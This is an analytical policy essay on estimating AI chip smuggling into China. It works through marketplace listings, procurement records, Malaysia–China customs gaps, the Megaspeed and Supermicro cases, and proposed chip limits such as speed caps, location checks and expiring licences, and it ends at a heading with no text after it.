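Grunewald and Fist (2025) report the most systematic search in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They ran automated searches of the shopping sites Taobao and JD.com and of Baidu Tieba, a forum that people often use as an informal marketplace, then checked by hand whether each result claimed to sell a controlled chip. By December 2024 they had found 132 such listings, 57 for servers (typically with eight chips each) and 75 for individual cards.

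They looked only for the H100 and H200, which came out after the controls began. Someone selling an A100 may have bought it lawfully before October 2022, but there are few lawful ways a genuine H100 could have reached a seller in China. H200 listings have since become more ambiguous. According to The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*, a Commerce Department official told Congress in July 2026 that a small number of H200 sales to China had gone through.

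Some sellers on Tieba said how many chips they had, with an average of about 1,200 for server sellers and 400 for card sellers. Applying those averages to all 57 server listings and 75 card listings gives 98,400, or about 100,000 H100s. Grunewald and Fist call this data patchy and probably unreliable, and treat the listings mainly as evidence that a smuggling trade exists.

Reporters found the same trade by talking to dealers. The *Wall Street Journal*'s *Underground Network* (2024) identifies more than 70 distributors and describes a student who carried chips into China for $100 each. Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* (2024) reports that buyers could usually get chips within weeks, in quantities too small for a technology giant but large enough for a start-up or a research group.

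A month later, The New York Times (2024) also reported an active trade. The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China* says the newspaper's reporters found dozens of suppliers in Shenzhen, and that several traders said customers often ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time. The trade has outlasted the crackdown of 2026. In November, Ferreira wrote that buyers could still find restricted chips in Shenzhen by asking the right person.

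### Why the listings don't add up to a total

A stock of 98,400 chips is suspiciously large. It is over 60% of the 159,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in during 2024, so more than seven months' supply would have been unsold at once. Epoch AI's estimate could be too low, but more likely the advertisements exaggerate the stock or count the same chips several times.

Delivery times support this explanation. A dealer who needs weeks to deliver a server probably doesn't have it in stock, and may only know a supplier who can get one. If five brokers each advertise the same supplier's 400 chips, the listings add up to 2,000. Some offers are also fraudulent or for counterfeit goods. If brokers advertise each real chip three times on average, and a quarter of the claimed stock doesn't exist, the 98,400 advertised chips represent only 24,600 real ones.

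The averages may also be too high. If dealers with large stocks are more likely to mention them, applying the average to dealers who don't mention theirs inflates the total. Some cards for sale may also be recycled rather than newly smuggled. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by an American computer hardware outlet, found Chinese repair shops that salvage parts from dead cards and rebuild the cards with more memory than Nvidia's own versions.

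Other errors make the count too low. Grunewald and Fist think large sales rarely appear on these sites, because big buyers get better prices and more reliable deliveries by negotiating directly with suppliers. They cite The Information's report on the order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. The Chinese buyer went to a broker in Malaysia, who helped it set up a local shell company with its own website. The broker also rented space in a data center, where the chips stayed for some weeks in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. The sale didn't need to be advertised, though it was six times the size of a card seller's average stock.

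A count of listings is also a poor measure of how fast chips are selling. There would be 132 listings online at any moment if sellers posted 66 a month and each stayed up for two months. There would also be 132 if they posted 264 a month and each stayed up for two weeks, although chips would be selling four times as fast. In a shortage, when chips sell quickly, the number of listings could fall while smuggling grows. Repeating the search every week and counting only new listings would give a better idea of the trend, as long as the share of duplicates and frauds didn't change much.

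Because the trade is lawful inside China, there are few Chinese raids or trials to show which sellers really had the chips. Sellers may also stop advertising openly if officials begin to pursue them, though the trade could continue in private. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls* reports that Beijing has already ordered customs officers to intercept some Nvidia chips at the border.

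### Estimating the sellers nobody found

Capture-recapture can estimate how many sellers a search has missed. Biologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and let them go, then later catch a second batch and see how many have marks. If a third of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a third of all the fish.

In an invented example, an analyst finds 130 chip sellers on one marketplace and 90 on another, and 30 sellers are in both samples. A third of the second sample (30 of 90) was also in the first, so the first sample should be about a third of all sellers:

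total sellers = first sample × second sample ÷ overlap = 130 × 90 ÷ 30 = 390

The analyst has seen 190 different sellers (130 + 90 − 30), so about 200 more remain unseen. Even if everything else is right, the overlap could easily have been 24 or 36 by chance instead of 30, which would give an estimated total of 488 or 325 sellers.

The formula assumes that sellers in the first sample are as likely as other sellers to appear in the second. Real sellers would often break this assumption. In the table, the true number of sellers is always 390 and only the overlap changes.

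| What happens | Overlap | Estimated sellers |
|---|---|---|
| The samples are independent | 30 | 390 |
| Many sellers post on both marketplaces | 60 | 195 |
| The marketplaces serve mostly separate groups | 10 | 1,170 |
| The analyst misses a third of the matches | 20 | 585 |
| New sellers replace 30% of the old ones between searches | 21 | 557 |

Cross-posting pushes the estimate down because dealers who advertise heavily are likely to appear in both samples, which makes the samples look more complete than they are. Separate markets can push the estimate up. If server dealers use one site and card dealers use the other, few dealers appear on both, and the small overlap makes the formula overestimate the hidden population. An analyst who noticed this could look for a second sample of each kind of dealer and estimate the two groups separately.

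Missed matches also push the estimate up, and they would be common because a dealer can use a different name on every site. Photographs of the goods could help. Many of the listings that Grunewald and Fist found included them, and a legible serial number would identify the same server under two sellers' names. Researchers could then estimate the number of servers instead of sellers, although dealers could easily blur the serial numbers.

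A third sample can show whether two samples are independent. Suppose sellers who appear on both Taobao and JD.com also appear on Tieba much more often than sellers on only one of the two sites. Then some sellers are easier to find than others, and an estimate from any two of the sites is probably too low.

Published totals such as the *Journal*'s 70 distributors and CNAS's 132 listings are not enough for this calculation. An analyst would have to match individual sellers across the searches, and one seller may have posted several of the 132 listings.

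Marketplace searches cannot find dealers who never advertise, but personal referrals might find some of them. Gamers Nexus says that each person in its investigation led it to at least one other, until it had followed the chain from smuggler to user. Referrals like these could provide a second sample, though it would favour people with many contacts. Even a perfect count of sellers would not give the number of chips sold, because one large dealer may sell more chips than a hundred small ones.

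### Chips named in contracts

Purchase records give details that advertisements leave out. A Chinese university, government institute or military unit may publish a tender that specifies the machine it wants, and later an award notice with the supplier's name and the price. Researchers can search these documents for the names of restricted chips.

*Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (C4ADS, 2026) reports that universities and research institutions in six cities, from Beijing to Kunming, bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. C4ADS's search covered 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. The chips were often a small part of a large order from a reseller with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

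The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, awarded a contract for a communications management platform that included four A100s. Of the four published examples, only this one is an awarded contract that names a restricted AI chip. Shanghai Maritime University was still seeking bids for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards. The other two examples are an order that included restricted networking equipment and an order for a facial recognition server of unspecified make.

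A contract for A100s doesn't prove smuggling, because many entered China lawfully before the ban. A review of procurement data by the Reuters journalist Eduardo Baptista has the same problem. He reported in March 2026 that four Chinese universities had bought Supermicro servers with restricted chips over the past year, but it was not clear where the servers came from. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*, the Harbin Institute of Technology bought a system with eight A100s and Beihang University bought a workstation with four.

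Both universities, however, are on the US Entity List. According to The Wire China, companies in China can lawfully sell Nvidia products to such universities only if they fall below certain technical thresholds, among other conditions. An A100 is well above those thresholds, so selling one to Harbin may break American rules even if the chip entered China lawfully years ago.

Contracts for H100s are better evidence of smuggling than contracts for H800s, which could be imported lawfully before October 2023. Burgiss (2025), in *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips*, found that the Guangdong Institute of Intelligent Science and Technology acquired ten H100s from a Shenzhen company in April 2024, and that Tsinghua University announced a purchase of H100 cards that June. Delivery under a Tsinghua contract for H800s was expected within ten working days of signing, so the supplier probably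 had the cards in China already, but it could have imported them lawfully before then.

*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) provides the largest set of military records. The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's military. Costello's employer, WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses, examined more than 3,800 procurement records. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) reports that military units sought Nvidia chips, by name or by specification, in more than 500 instances between 2019 and 2025.

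Costello told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. That overstates the records, which show that suppliers agreed to deliver chips but don't document final delivery. Some of the requests also predate the controls. A later contract to repair or expand the same server would be much better evidence that it had arrived.

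### Good leads, poor totals

Even an unfulfilled contract gives investigators names to pursue. Costello traced a network of 374 companies, including shell companies and commercial middlemen. A regulator could check which of them also appear in the sales records of server makers. Investigators can sometimes start from one identified machine. Bonifacic (2026), in *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*, reports that Bloomberg traced a GB300 server rack in China back to the manufacturer Gigabyte Technology.

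Companies that appear in purchase records don't all deserve the same suspicion. Nvidia lists more than 120 Chinese companies as partners, and The Wire China found that at least 23 of them had won bids since 2022 to supply universities, companies and labs that are on the Entity List because of their military ties. But the records don't show that every deal included Nvidia products. One of the partners, Shandong Yiran, said that none of its contracts with military buyers included them.

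The contracts are almost useless for measuring total smuggling. At the rate C4ADS found, research institutions would buy about 100 restricted chips a year. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 is 480,000 H100e, several thousand times as many. The gap exists mainly because private companies such as DeepSeek, which probably want far more chips than universities do, don't have to publish their purchases. C4ADS also counted only chips named explicitly in the documents, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

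Counting tenders can also overstate purchases. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which works for China's military cyber force, failed to complete some of its bids for American hardware after the controls began and had to relist them in another form. Counting both versions would record two purchases where there may have been one or none. Some contracts are also for rented computing. Burgiss describes a two-year agreement that gave Huazhong University of Science and Technology the use of H800s, which the supplier may have had since before the ban.

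The small number of chips that the Chinese military requested in the WireScreen records doesn't show that it can do without Nvidia, because the records are incomplete and some military tasks need few chips. In January 2024, for example, a military cybersecurity unit sought four A100 servers that could run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords. Nvidia has argued from the small numbers that the military doesn't depend on its chips. Its spokesman John Rizzo told the *Times* that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the military requested in the records.

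### The chips on China Telecom's network

In October 2026, the Israeli security company Lava detected 32 restricted B300 chips on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned telecommunications company, according to Liu in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*. Lava found them without using any contract or advertisement. Dexter (2026) explains in *Запрещенные ускорители Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 обнаружили в сети китайского государственного оператора* that somebody had left DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia tool that data center operators use to monitor the chips in their servers, open to the internet without a password, so Lava could read which chips were installed.

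The finding therefore rests on the chips' own telemetry, which the operator exposed by accident. The telemetry is strong evidence of the chip type and of a link to China Telecom, but Lava could not establish where the chips were. China Telecom also operates outside China, and telecommunications companies carry traffic for customers who own their own servers. If the chips are in China, they are almost certainly there illegally, but if they are elsewhere, their owner may have bought them lawfully.

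Nvidia had earlier said that diverted chips make up less than 0.5% of installed hardware. Lava's discovery can't be used to test that figure, because nobody knows how many operators leave their monitoring tools exposed. If an analyst found that one in 1,000 B300s at known sites elsewhere was visible this way, the 32 chips would suggest about 32,000 on Chinese networks. But 32 chips fill only four servers, and one careless administrator may have set up all four, in which case the estimate would rest on a single observation.

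### When buyers stop naming chips

A buyer who knows that foreign researchers read procurement notices has a reason to reveal less. Costello found that records often disguised American chips inside "domestic" Chinese servers. According to the *Times*, the military took about a year to adapt and began to buy through new kinds of companies that hid its role. The Wire China found records that conceal the purchaser's name and tenders that matched Nvidia chips' specifications without naming the chips.

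The buyers may have been reacting to the export controls rather than to publicity, and many still name the chips. For the *Times*'s 2024 investigation, C4ADS reviewed over 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. The article appeared in August 2024, yet C4ADS still found chips named in contracts from 2025.

If buyers do become more careful, the number of named chips will be a misleading measure of the trend in purchases. Suppose institutions buy 100 restricted chips in one year and name 60 of them, then buy 150 the next year and name only 30. The number of named chips falls by half even though purchases rise by 50%.

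Searching for specifications can find some of the missing purchases, because a buyer has to tell suppliers roughly what to deliver. Tsinghua's H800 contract, for instance, specified 94 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.9 terabytes per second, which few other chips would match. But a buyer can write looser requirements that a Chinese chip would also meet, or invite bids privately. Exposed monitoring tools are even easier to hide, since a password would have kept Lava from seeing any of the 32 chips.

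## What do gaps in customs records and chip inventories reveal?

A buyer can stop naming chips in its contracts, but a server that crosses a border usually leaves a record in two countries, and a smuggler who falsifies one record may not falsify the other. Analysts compare the two countries' records of the same trade, called mirror trade data, to find what is missing from one of them. Similarly, an inventory check compares the chips a company bought with the chips it can show an inspector.

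Gaps in customs records and chip inventories can show the quantity of missing goods, which is hard to get from prices or advertisements. However, goods can be missing from a record for lawful reasons.

### How missing imports exposed tax evasion

The classic study of mirror trade data is about taxes. Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared what Hong Kong recorded as exports to mainland China in 1998 with what China recorded as imports from Hong Kong. Chinese tariffs and value-added tax added up to 36% on average, so an importer could save a lot by understating a shipment's value or calling it something else. For 1,663 products, the two economists calculated:

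gap = log(exports recorded by Hong Kong) − log(imports recorded by China)

The gap was wider for products with higher taxes, as we would expect if importers were evading tax. With each extra percentage point of tax, the imports China recorded fell by about 3% relative to the exports Hong Kong recorded. For example, if China recorded $80 of imports for every $100 of exports at a tax of 30%, it would record only about $60 at a tax of 40%. The effect was so strong that raising the average tax rate would have reduced China's revenue.

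In 1996, for example, Chinese taxes on similar kinds of furniture differed by as much as 20 percentage points on average, and the gap in customs records was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed kinds than for the least taxed. After China made the rates uniform in 1997, the 64% difference shrank to about 3%.

Much of the evasion was mislabelling, with importers declaring goods as other products. A product's gap was larger when similar products had lower taxes. After allowing for this, Fisman and Wei found no evidence that importers under-reported the total quantity of goods.

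The average gap alone would have been misleading because it was negative. For a typical product, China recorded more imports from Hong Kong than Hong Kong recorded as direct exports, probably because Chinese customs mistakenly recorded some goods from elsewhere, such as Taiwan, as coming from Hong Kong itself. Hong Kong handled over five times as many of these goods as it exported directly. But the mistake was unrelated to tax rates, so it could not explain why more value went missing where taxes were higher.

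### The gap between Malaysia and China

In September 2026, Epoch AI applied the method to chips. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

This gap is the opposite of the one tax evasion produces. Tax evaders hide goods from the importing country, in this case China, so the goods are missing from its records. A chip smuggler mainly breaks export rules, and so has more reason to hide a server when it leaves Malaysia than when it arrives in China.

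Prices in the known smuggling cases range from $25,000 to $50,000 per chip. At those prices, the whole gap would amount to between 64,000 and 128,000 chips.

Enough hardware was entering Malaysia to make this possible. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. TrendForce (2025) put Malaysia's imports of AI chips and similar processors at $5.33 billion from February to April 2025. The two-year gap is smaller than that three-month total, so even if smuggling explains the entire gap, most of the hardware that entered Malaysia probably went elsewhere or stayed there.

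Juniewicz says only that the data are consistent with smuggling. This caution is justified, because in Fisman and Wei's study China also recorded more trade than its partner did for a typical product, probably because of ordinary confusion about re-exports.

### Innocent explanations that are large enough

| Explanation | How it could widen the gap | Could it reach $3.2 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | China's import values include shipping and insurance, but Malaysia's export values do not | No, these costs are small for servers |
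| Timing | Servers that left Malaysia in December 2023 arrived in January 2024 | No, China's imports averaged only $0.16 billion a month |
| Country of origin | China credits Malaysia with servers that Malaysia exported to a third country | Yes |
| Re-exports | Servers pass through Malaysia without entering its export figures | Yes, if China then records them as Malaysian |
| Misclassification | Malaysia records the servers as another product | Yes |
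| Server assembly in Malaysia | Malaysian factories supply servers that reach China through a third country | Only together with the country-of-origin problem |

Even a large difference in declared prices would not explain the whole gap. If every Chinese importer declared a black-market price of twice the ordinary one, and every Malaysian exporter declared the ordinary price, China's $3.8 billion would equal $1.9 billion at the prices Malaysian exporters declared. That is still more than three times what Malaysia recorded.

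The country-of-origin problem is more serious. Customs authorities generally attribute imports to the country that made the goods, while exporters declare the destination they know about. Suppose a Malaysian factory sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, which resells it to a company in Shanghai. Malaysia records an export to Singapore, and China records an import from Malaysia. The records disagree even though everyone filled in the forms correctly, and if the server contains no restricted chips, nobody has broken a chip rule. A server shipped directly from the factory to Shanghai should appear in both countries' records, so Malaysian assembly alone doesn't create a gap.

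The same convention complicates the smuggling explanation. If smugglers bring Taiwanese-made servers through Malaysia, China should record them as imports from Taiwan. The servers would add to the Malaysian figure only if the importer declared the wrong origin, or if Chinese customs made the kind of mistake it once made with Hong Kong.

An analyst could test whether lawful resale explains the $3.2 billion gap by looking up Malaysia's server exports to Singapore, Hong Kong and other places that resell to China. If these exports came to much less than the gap, lawful resale could not explain all of it. If they came to much more, the gap would be weak evidence of smuggling.

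Misclassification can be innocent or criminal. The international customs codes distinguish complete computers from parts but have no separate category for servers with restricted chips. An exporter might honestly record a partly assembled server as parts, while the Chinese importer records it as a server. But Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Malaysian authorities stopped $12.2 million of servers that someone had falsely declared as other goods and planned to send on to another Asian country. A $3.2 billion gap would require about 260 shipments of that size, or more than two a week for two years.

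Adding up all computers and computer parts would show whether misclassification within that group caused the gap. If Malaysia's total exports to China matched China's total imports from Malaysia, the servers had left Malaysia under another code in the group. If the gap remained, they had left under an unrelated description, gone through a third country or not appeared in Malaysia's exports at all. Neither result would show whether the servers contained restricted chips.

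The best test would compare several gaps, as Fisman and Wei did, instead of relying on the size of one. Hard drives and ordinary laptops also move between Malaysia and China, but chip rules give no one a reason to smuggle them. If China's figures for these products were also about six times Malaysia's, the server gap would probably reflect normal differences in record-keeping. If the two countries' figures roughly agreed, smuggling would become a much more likely explanation for the server gap.

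Rule changes allow another comparison. Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025) reports that since 14 July 2025, exporters of high-performance American AI chips have needed a permit and have had to give the Malaysian government at least 30 days' notice. This gave smugglers a new reason to avoid declaring servers. If the share of China's server imports missing from Malaysia's records rose after that date, while the share for laptops did not, customs conventions would be unlikely to explain the rise. The total value of the gap would be less informative, because the permit rule may also have deterred some smugglers.

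Shipping routes can also point to evasion. *Offshoring Tariff Evasion* (Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei, 2005) found that exporters sent a larger share of goods through Hong Kong when Chinese tariffs were higher, although this brought no legal tax advantage. An analyst could similarly check whether indirect routes to China became more common for servers than for other electronics after October 2022. But some companies might have chosen those routes for lawful reasons, such as moving their factories out of China.

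For now, the Malaysian gap is a good reason to investigate trade on that route, but it is a poor estimate of how much smuggling happens there. Lawful resale through third countries could account for much of the gap. The gap also misses some smuggling, because neither country records chips carried undeclared in a suitcase, and both record servers that the exporter declares openly.

### Individual shipments

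Some customs data list individual shipments, unlike total trade figures, which can't identify a smuggler. C4ADS identified 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong or mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s.

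These records are better evidence of chip diversion than the Malaysian gap because they identify the product. Resale through a third country is also a much weaker innocent explanation when restricted chips are going to Hong Kong, which American chip controls treat as part of China. An investigator can trace the companies involved and ask what licences they had.

However, the shipments are almost useless as a measure of volume. Their combined value is only 0.4% of the Malaysian gap, and the single shipment that Malaysia stopped in October 2026 was worth nearly as much as all 50. C4ADS could count only shipments whose records explicitly mentioned the chips, so a search like this mainly finds exporters who described their goods accurately. Mirror data are better at finding exporters who did not, so the two methods probably detect mostly different shipments.

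### Megaspeed's missing chips

An inventory check on a company uses a simple calculation:

missing chips = chips bought − chips lawfully sold, returned or scrapped − chips found

The most prominent example is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US authorities suspect of diverting chips to China. According to C4ADS, press reports describe it as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. At $25,000 to $37,500 per chip, that would be about 120,000 to 180,000 chips. Epoch AI cites reports that the company holds tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported.

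Such a large shortfall is suspicious, but some of it could come from double counting in customs records. If a company imports a server into Malaysia and later moves it to its own data center in Indonesia, the server is recorded as an import twice. Suppose Megaspeed's records show 150,000 imported chips, but a fifth of those are repeats. The company would have bought only 120,000 chips, and an analyst who didn't notice the repeats would wrongly report 30,000 as missing. Chips could also be in storage or at a site the inspectors did not visit.

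Serial numbers would resolve most of this uncertainty. They would show whether two import entries referred to the same server, and an investigator could ask Megaspeed to account for each missing server. A total alone is easier to dispute, and a company could reach the expected total by buying or borrowing other hardware before the count.

Megaspeed denies breaking export rules (Constantin, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026), citing CNBC, says the company calls media reports about its business "not supported by verifiable evidence" and has hired outside lawyers to investigate them. According to the Thai news report *Megaspeed ดึงทีมกฎหมายสหรัฐฯ ตรวจสต็อกชิป Nvidia ยันโปร่งใสไร้เอี่ยวจีน* (posttoday, 2026), the company engaged an American law firm to count its Nvidia chips. Because Megaspeed is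 paying for the count, it will be convincing only if outsiders can check the serial numbers against the sellers' records.

Later allegations involve much larger amounts. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* reports that Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped secure more than $7.5 billion of imports and move 240,000 banned chips to China, mostly H100s and H200s. That is about $31,000 of imports per chip, close to the ordinary price, so if all the chips came from those imports, nearly all of the imports would have gone to China.

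That is hard to reconcile with a shortfall of tens of thousands of chips. It also doesn't fit Megaspeed's known business. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), the company bought at least $4.6 billion worth of servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Perhaps the 240,000 chips include some from other importers, or one of the figures is wrong.

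Investigators can also use import records to check a supplier's claims. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips afterwards, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both can be true, because other companies sell servers built around Nvidia's chips, and Megaspeed could have received the chips that way.

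An inventory check shows that chips are missing but not where they went. In November 2026, Bonifacic reported that the Chinese data center where Bloomberg had found a restricted server rack was linked to Huang. Even if that rack once belonged to Megaspeed, it would account for only a tiny part of the shortfall. Some of the missing chips may be outside China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* describes Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through Hong Kong, including at least one that says it got them from Malaysia.

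The case is still open. Grunewald writes that the Justice Department has taken over the investigation from the Commerce Department.

A regulator could try the same check on a whole country by comparing its chip imports with its data centers. At $40,000 per chip, the $5.33 billion that Malaysia imported in three months of 2025 would buy about 133,000 chips. At 2 kilowatts each, they would need roughly 270 MW of data center capacity, easily enough to see in satellite images. If Malaysia's data centers didn't grow by about that much over the following year or two, the regulator would have reason to ask where the chips were.

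### Supermicro and the inspection that failed

Prosecutors accuse people associated with Supermicro of conspiring to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and the case shows how an inventory check can fail. The alleged scheme began around October 2023, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report.

The alleged front company had no room for the servers it was buying. A seller can notice this kind of inventory gap without a site visit, using only a list of orders and a rough idea of the customer's buildings.

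In December 2025, a Commerce Department officer inspected servers that the buyer supposedly had in storage. According to the indictment, the real servers had already gone to China, and a contractor named Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun helped stage dummy servers and made false statements to the officer. The authorities arrested Supermicro co-founder Wally Liaw on 19 March 2026 (BISI, *AI Chip Smuggling*), about three months after the inspection but almost two and a half years after the scheme allegedly began.

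An inspector who only counts boxes can therefore miss that all the real servers are gone. Switching servers on and reading the chips' identities electronically would be a better test, and the inspector wouldn't need to check every server. If 10% of the servers were fake, a random sample of 30 would include at least one fake about 96% of the time. If only 1% were fake, the inspector would need a sample of about 300 for similar confidence. The inspector has to choose the sample, because an owner hiding fakes would offer the real servers.

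Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw denies the charges. Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men charged.

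Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report that Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees. They allegedly helped forge documents to cover up illegal exports.

Sun's plea leaves little doubt that diversion happened, but it doesn't establish that all $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. A trial might not either, because prosecutors can prove a conspiracy without tracing every server.

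### Why diversion is easier to measure than other evasion

A diverted chip is missing from the site where its buyer was supposed to keep it. With complete sales records and honest access to every declared site, a regulator could measure diversion by subtracting the number of chips found at those sites from the number sold, without knowing anything about the black market in China. Real records are far from complete, but better serial numbers and more inspections would reduce the error.

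Other kinds of evasion don't leave this sort of gap. Unlocking a chip in its rack or putting it to a forbidden use doesn't change any customs form or inventory. If the law firm finds every chip that Megaspeed bought, the company will have a strong defence against the charge of smuggling, but the count won't show who has been using the chips.

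## What would show that a chip's built-in limit had been removed?

An unlocked chip can stay in its rack and pass an inventory check, so signs of unlocking have to come from chip prices and from what the chips do when running.

There is almost no public evidence about AI chips whose built-in limits have been removed, partly because no American rule has yet required such limits. The closest case involves gaming cards that Nvidia capped in 2021 to discourage cryptocurrency miners.

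### The main built-in limits

A speed cap holds a chip below a set number of operations per second. A networking cap slows the links between chips, which hurts training much more than inference because chips that train a model together must exchange far more data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside. The group could still run a model that answers users' questions, but it would be nearly useless as part of a larger training run.

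A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 km of the server. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the best accuracy in practice is about 20 miles, as cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A location check limits a chip only if the chip acts on the result. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that chips slow down or switch themselves off when they enter an unauthorised area.

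The strictest limit is a licence that runs out. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version. A regulator issues a small file that allows one named chip a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace its work. The chip checks the regulator's cryptographic signature, records the licence as used and counts down. At zero it stops until it gets another licence. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last an H100 about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

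Public documents suggest that the H100 already has the security features that licensing requires, so Petrie thinks a firmware update (a change to the chip's basic software) could add licensing to chips already sold. He estimates three months for a working prototype and six for a sturdier version.

Researchers tend to favour networking caps over speed caps. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five include networking caps, four include kill switches, three include licences of Petrie's type and only two include speed caps.

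### What the law required in December 2026

As of early December 2026, American law did not require AI chips to have any of these limits, though Congress was close to requiring some way of tracking them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century.

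The Chip Security Act has become less demanding between versions. An August 2025 text from the House Rules Committee (2025) would have required chips to have a location verification mechanism before they could be exported. As Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the March 2026 version accepts several kinds of "chip security mechanism", including periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners can prepare for a periodic inspection, and the dummy servers in the Supermicro case suggest that this objection is valid.

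The Commerce Department would have a year to impose the requirement, so a law signed in December 2026 might not take effect until December 2027. Even then, an owner could comply using chips that don't limit themselves. Reuters reported in 2025 that Representative Bill Foster planned a bill that would go further and stop unlicensed chips from starting up. But *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the draft Chip Security Act avoided mandatory kill switches and left the idea of slowing chips down for a later study.

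Accounts differ on how hard even tracking would be. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the mandates, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

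Nvidia has since taken a partial step on its own. On 30 November it said that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the chips' identity and location. It gave no start date. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the records are used in Commerce Department audits. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite as the world total.

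Fleet Intelligence is a telemetry tool rather than a limit on the chip. Martin (2026) explains in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that it can also check a chip's integrity cryptographically. This check might expose altered firmware. A regulator who could count on such reports from every chip would need much less evidence from outside the chips.

### Why ordinary checks find nothing

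Suppose a company in a permitted country buys 10,000 speed-capped chips, installs them where it said it would, and then removes the caps. The customs forms would still be accurate, an inspector would find every serial number, and satellite images would show the same data center as before.

An inspector might find more by opening the servers. Petrie recommends tamper-evident hardware so that a random inspection could reveal physical interference, but an owner who unlocked the chips through software might leave no mark on them. Employees might also reveal the unlocking, since someone has to unlock 10,000 chips and keep them unlocked. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective against many kinds of violation.

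A strong AI model could also raise suspicion if the company's capped chips were too slow to have trained it. But the company could have rented faster chips elsewhere.

### The price gap between locked and unlocked chips

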